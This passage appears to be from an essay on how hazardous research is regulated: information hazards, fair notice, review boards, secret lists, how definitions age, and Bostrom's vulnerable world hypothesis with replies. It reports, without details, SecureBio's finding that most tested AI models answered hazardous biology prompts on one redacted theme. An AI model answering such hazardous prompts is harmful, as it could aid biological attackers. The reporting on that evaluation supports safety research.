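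Suppose an attacker is considering 1,000 approaches, of which ten would work. Trying them in random order, the attacker would need about 91 attempts on average to find a working one. If a regulator published a list of 20 approaches that included all ten, the average would fall to about two.

The more detailed a rule is, the more it can help an attacker. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the seven outcomes in the American gain-of-function policy, since anyone could guess that a more transmissible virus is more dangerous. A list of the changes known to produce those outcomes would help laboratories decide whether the policy covers their work, but it would also show an attacker which changes to make.

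SecureBio faced this choice when it published *BioTIER*, a paper on its test of AI refusals. On one hazardous theme, most of the 52 models answered every prompt. The theme also accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. *BioTIER* gives these figures but replaces the theme's name with a code, because publishing the name would have helped other people find hazardous questions that models answer, as well as helping developers fix the problem. Organisations with a record in AI safety research can request the data.

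That seems a sensible compromise, but a reader who doesn't know the theme of these prompts can't argue that SecureBio put it in the wrong tier. If nearly every company's model answers them, the reader also can't tell whether the companies all overlooked a hazard or considered the theme and judged it acceptable.

Concealment can also backfire. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar risk when they announced cryptographic weaknesses without naming the algorithms. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his paper gives a reason to consider secrecy but not a general case for it.

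### Fair notice

Vague rules conflict with the legal requirement that people can tell in advance whether a rule covers them, which American lawyers call fair notice. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the US Supreme Court said that vague laws trap innocent people and let officials decide each case as they please. It added that when such laws touch on free speech, people also avoid much that the law allows.

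Research rules can fail in the same ways. NIH's leaders and reviewers used the same definition but disagreed about which tuberculosis projects to suspend. Researchers who can't tell whether a 3% risk counts as "non-trivial" have good reason to choose another project.

American law gives scientists less protection from vague rules than one might expect, because most of these rules are conditions of funding. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required a federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. The Court accepted that such wording might be too vague for a criminal law, but thought vagueness mattered less when the government was acting as a patron. A vagueness challenge to the gain-of-function policy would probably fail for the same reason. The argument would be stronger against a five-year funding ban, because a ban looks more like a punishment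 than a refusal to fund.

A secret rule gives people no notice of what it requires, and its mistakes can last a long time. In 2006 a US surveillance court began approving the bulk collection of telephone records under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The people affected could not object, since they did not know how the court had read that word. A leak revealed the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeal court held that the law had never authorised it.

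### Boards, rulings, appeals and lists

One response is to keep the public wording general and have trusted people apply it to cases. An expert board can examine details that would be unsafe to publish. It is difficult for a board to judge cases consistently, and few biosecurity boards have measured whether they do.

Machine learning offers a rough comparison. In 2014 its leading conference, now called NeurIPS, sent 166 papers to two independent committees, which disagreed about 26% of them. The conference accepted about 22.5% of papers, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed about 35% of the time:

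2 × 0.225 × 0.775 = 0.35

The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Judging quality is different from judging danger, and a biosecurity board would spend much longer on each project. Still, whether a borderline project is approved may well depend on who reviews it. The American board that considered the H5N1 papers reversed its advice within four months, though by then it had received revised manuscripts.

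The 2026 gain-of-function policy gives the whole US government a single review board, so a project shouldn't get different advice from different agencies. The government will name the board's members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. White House officials may also check a sample of studies for consistency between agencies. A more direct check would be to send a few projects to two separate panels and publish how often they disagreed.

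A binding advance ruling could give a researcher more certainty. The researcher describes a plan, an official decides whether the rule forbids it, and the government can't later reverse that decision. The US tax authority already issues such rulings to individual taxpayers, often for a fee of tens of thousands of dollars. It publishes the rulings without names, and other people can learn from them but can't rely on them as precedents.

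Advance rulings suit tax better than experiments because a taxpayer usually knows what a transaction will involve, whereas a biologist may get a surprising result that the ruling doesn't cover. Someone could also submit many slightly different plans to locate a confidential boundary, so officials would have to know who was asking and watch for patterns. The 2026 policy offers less protection than an advance ruling. Its board makes a recommendation to the funding agency, with no promise that a researcher who follows it is safe from later penalties.

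The policy also sets out no appeal process. The older select agent rules let a laboratory contest the denial or loss of its registration in writing. The best-known test of secret criteria is the American No Fly List. For years, travellers who complained received letters that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on it. A federal judge ruled in 2014 that this was unconstitutional, and the government soon told seven of the 13 people in the case that they were not on the list. It also began giving some Americans an unclassified summary of its reasons for listing them. An appeal court accepted the revised procedure in 2019. People can therefore contest a secret judgement to some extent, but only if someone tells them that it exists and roughly why it was made.

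Confidential lists are harder to contest, because an entry can go out of date without outsiders noticing. American agencies have used such a list to decide which patent applications might need secrecy orders. A 1971 version, released decades later, included solar generators more than 20% efficient, a level many rooftop panels now exceed. Newer technology can at least keep a list secret while many companies use it. SecureDNA, a free DNA screening service, uses cryptography to let a provider check an order without seeing the hazard list or revealing the order to whoever holds the list. But a customer whose order matches a hidden entry still can't judge whether the entry is right.

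Publishing statistics is the easiest remedy, but statistics can be accurate without being informative. The US Justice Department reported that it made 212 applications for business records to the surveillance court in 2012. Nobody could have guessed from that number that a few of the resulting orders covered millions of people's calls. The gain-of-function board must publish its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive information. To show how well the definition works, the board would also need to report how many projects it considered, changed and rejected, how long each took, and the outcomes of some anonymised cases. Those cases would gradually clarify the vague wording, though each would also reveal a little more about where the danger lies.

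### How fast definitions age

A definition that is clear and fair when officials write it may still stop matching the danger. Some kinds of definition last much longer than others, and the schedules for reviewing them vary too:

| What the rule points to | How it goes out of date | Planned review |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (Biological Weapons Convention) | Hardly at all since 1972 | About every five years |
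| Outcomes (2026 gain-of-function policy) | The outcomes last, but judgements of which experiments risk them change | At least every four years |
| Named organisms (select agent list) | When a new or altered organism appears | At least every two years |
| Training compute (California's SB 53) | By a factor of about six a year | Every year from 2027 |

The review intervals are in roughly the right order, with the definitions that go out of date fastest reviewed most often. California's interval suits a compute threshold, which would be wrong by a factor of about 1,300 if left unchanged for four years. Some measurements go out of date even faster, such as the AI refusal rates that changed within weeks when SecureBio repeated its test.

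Reviewing the gain-of-function policy every four years seems reasonable for its wording, because scientists have worried about much the same outcomes since 2004, but four years seems too long for the judgements behind that wording. AI design tools have gone from simple proteins to working viral genomes since 2023, so a reviewer who still relied on 2023 assumptions about what was "highly unlikely" would have been wrong well before the next review was due.

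The White House science office can update the policy sooner, and the funding agencies must send it any suggested changes in their annual reports. But a review does not guarantee a prompt revision. The 2026 policy came out more than ten months late.

A temporary pause can tolerate a definition that ages badly, because the pause may end before the definition has drifted far. A ban meant to last indefinitely has to survive one revision after another. If each four-yearly review had a 10% chance of missing an important new hazard, the chance of at least one such miss in 40 years would be:

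1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

A mistake in the other direction, banning harmless research, may last even longer because nobody does the work that would show it was harmless. The people who understand the field also retire, and few students train in a subject they aren't allowed to practise. After forty years, the people reviewing the ban could know less about the research than those who first banned it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

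Some dangers might leave no time to revise the rules. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In that world, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government that banned nuclear physics could not have explained the ban either, and some of the banned physicists would have worked out the reason.

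Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means killing at least 15% of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

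The case for surveillance rests on ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the idea. Controlling materials fails if they are everywhere. Deterrence fails against people who don't care whether they are caught, and changing people's motives would have to work on nearly everyone. The remaining defense against destructive individuals is policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

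Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear. AI programs would classify what each wearer was doing and send anything suspicious to an officer. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Because a discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, states might have to build the system in advance and keep it mostly switched off. Bostrom acknowledges that it could entrench a despotic government and does not decide whether, on balance, it should be built. He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories.

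All this assumes that the system can recognise a dangerous act. Bostrom asks whether observers could distinguish such acts from behaviour nobody wants to prohibit, but says only that it depends on the scenario. Nearly everyone agrees that destroying a city is wrong, but the system has to spot the preparations. In the imagined case, the preparations involve household objects, so the programs would need an exact description of the forbidden arrangement. Programmers and officers around the world might then have to know the secret that Szilard was trying to keep. If nobody had yet realised that the discovery was dangerous, there would be no description to use.

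The base rate is also very low. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack whatever the penalty. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. He suggests that after the loss of a few cities, the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, even a system that caught all 8,000 could wrongly condemn no more than 800,000 others, or one person in 10,000, while watching everything that everyone did. In Bostrom's scheme, an alarm usually leads first to a question or a closer look. This would clear many people, but the officer would still need to be able to recognize an innocent explanation.

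### Replies to Bostrom

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as random. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that researchers first map which technologies lead to which others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and find the dangerous branches. Governments could then steer research away from those branches, instead of waiting for a threat and policing everyone. He accepts that the map would be hard to make, but notes that experts have often called feasible technologies impossible.

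A map like this would help with every definition in this field, because regulators could see which harmless-looking work was close to a hazard. It would also be an enormous attention hazard. Its owners would have to keep the most useful parts secret, and researchers would again face restrictions they could not check.

Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation, so heavy surveillance could enlarge the group it was meant to stop. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel can't show how large the effect is. *Democratising Risk* uses the more general term "response risk" for the danger that a remedy does more harm than good. In the subtitle of *Existential security*, Hobson and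 Corry (2023) ask whether such security would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who takes the hypothesis more seriously than most critics, observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that naming a danger can help bring it about. Early warnings about AI, he notes, seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to found what became leading AI companies. He also stresses that some dangers are hard to foresee. Without modern physics, it would seem absurd that bringing two inert lumps of material together could destroy a city. This is a problem for both Ćirković's map and Bostrom's monitors, because neither can cover a danger that nobody understands yet.

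Nielsen suspects that there are better answers than mass surveillance, but thinks it worth asking whether anyone could design a system that is very strongly guaranteed to protect people's liberties while suppressing catastrophic risks. Nielsen calls this "provably beneficial surveillance" and leaves the design for later work. Outside oversight and independent operators might prevent many abuses, but someone would still have to define a catastrophic risk precisely enough for the system to detect it.

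### Research needed to revise the rule

Revising a definition well may require the research it restricts, as happened with genetic engineering. In 1976, after the Asilomar meeting, NIH issued strict rules for combining DNA from different organisms, although nobody knew how dangerous the work was. Government scientists then tested in a high-containment laboratory whether bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus could infect mice, an experiment that a complete ban would have prevented. The results, published in 1979, were largely reassuring and supported the case for relaxing the rules, though critics doubted that one virus could settle the question for others.

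The 2026 gain-of-function policy has no such exception. Its 30-day emergency review speeds up decisions on potentially dangerous research but doesn't lift the ban on research that meets the full definition. When officials review the definition, by July 2030, they will have to judge the banned experiments using evidence from computer models, safer organisms, natural outbreaks, accidents and whatever work other countries or private laboratories have done.

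A lasting limit on AI training would raise the same problem. Somebody has to try a new method to learn whether it lets a smaller training run reach a forbidden capability. Regulators could extrapolate from older models, but their estimates would get worse the longer the limit lasted.

The obvious solution is to license a few laboratories to do restricted work under supervision. The longest-running example is smallpox. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the live virus, and the World Health Organization must approve their research on it. Their research has supported new drugs, vaccines and tests. It has also given governments a reason to keep postponing the destruction of the stocks, which they once planned for 1999.

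Exceptions can also come to cover much of what a rule was meant to stop. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said in 2017 that the 2014 funding pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had since made exceptions for ten of them. These numbers alone don't show whether the pause had caught a lot of work that should have continued or NIH was generous with exceptions.

Smallpox is a favourable case because the exception covers one virus in two places. A laboratory licensed to test forbidden AI training methods would learn how to build more capable models than anyone else was allowed to have. Its staff could leave with that knowledge, and rival states might suspect the licence was a cover for a secret programme. To reassure them, the licensing body would have to judge who was doing the work and why, as inspectors of biological defence programmes have always had to do. Allowing foreign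 inspectors into the laboratory would increase trust but also spread the knowledge further.

Even if the exception is run perfectly, the regulator must still decide what to publish. If the licensed scientists find that an unlisted method is dangerous, adding it to the public list would reveal to everyone that it works. The regulator could instead widen the rule without giving a reason, but researchers would then have to trust that the new prohibition was justified, which is what Szilard would have had to ask of his colleagues.
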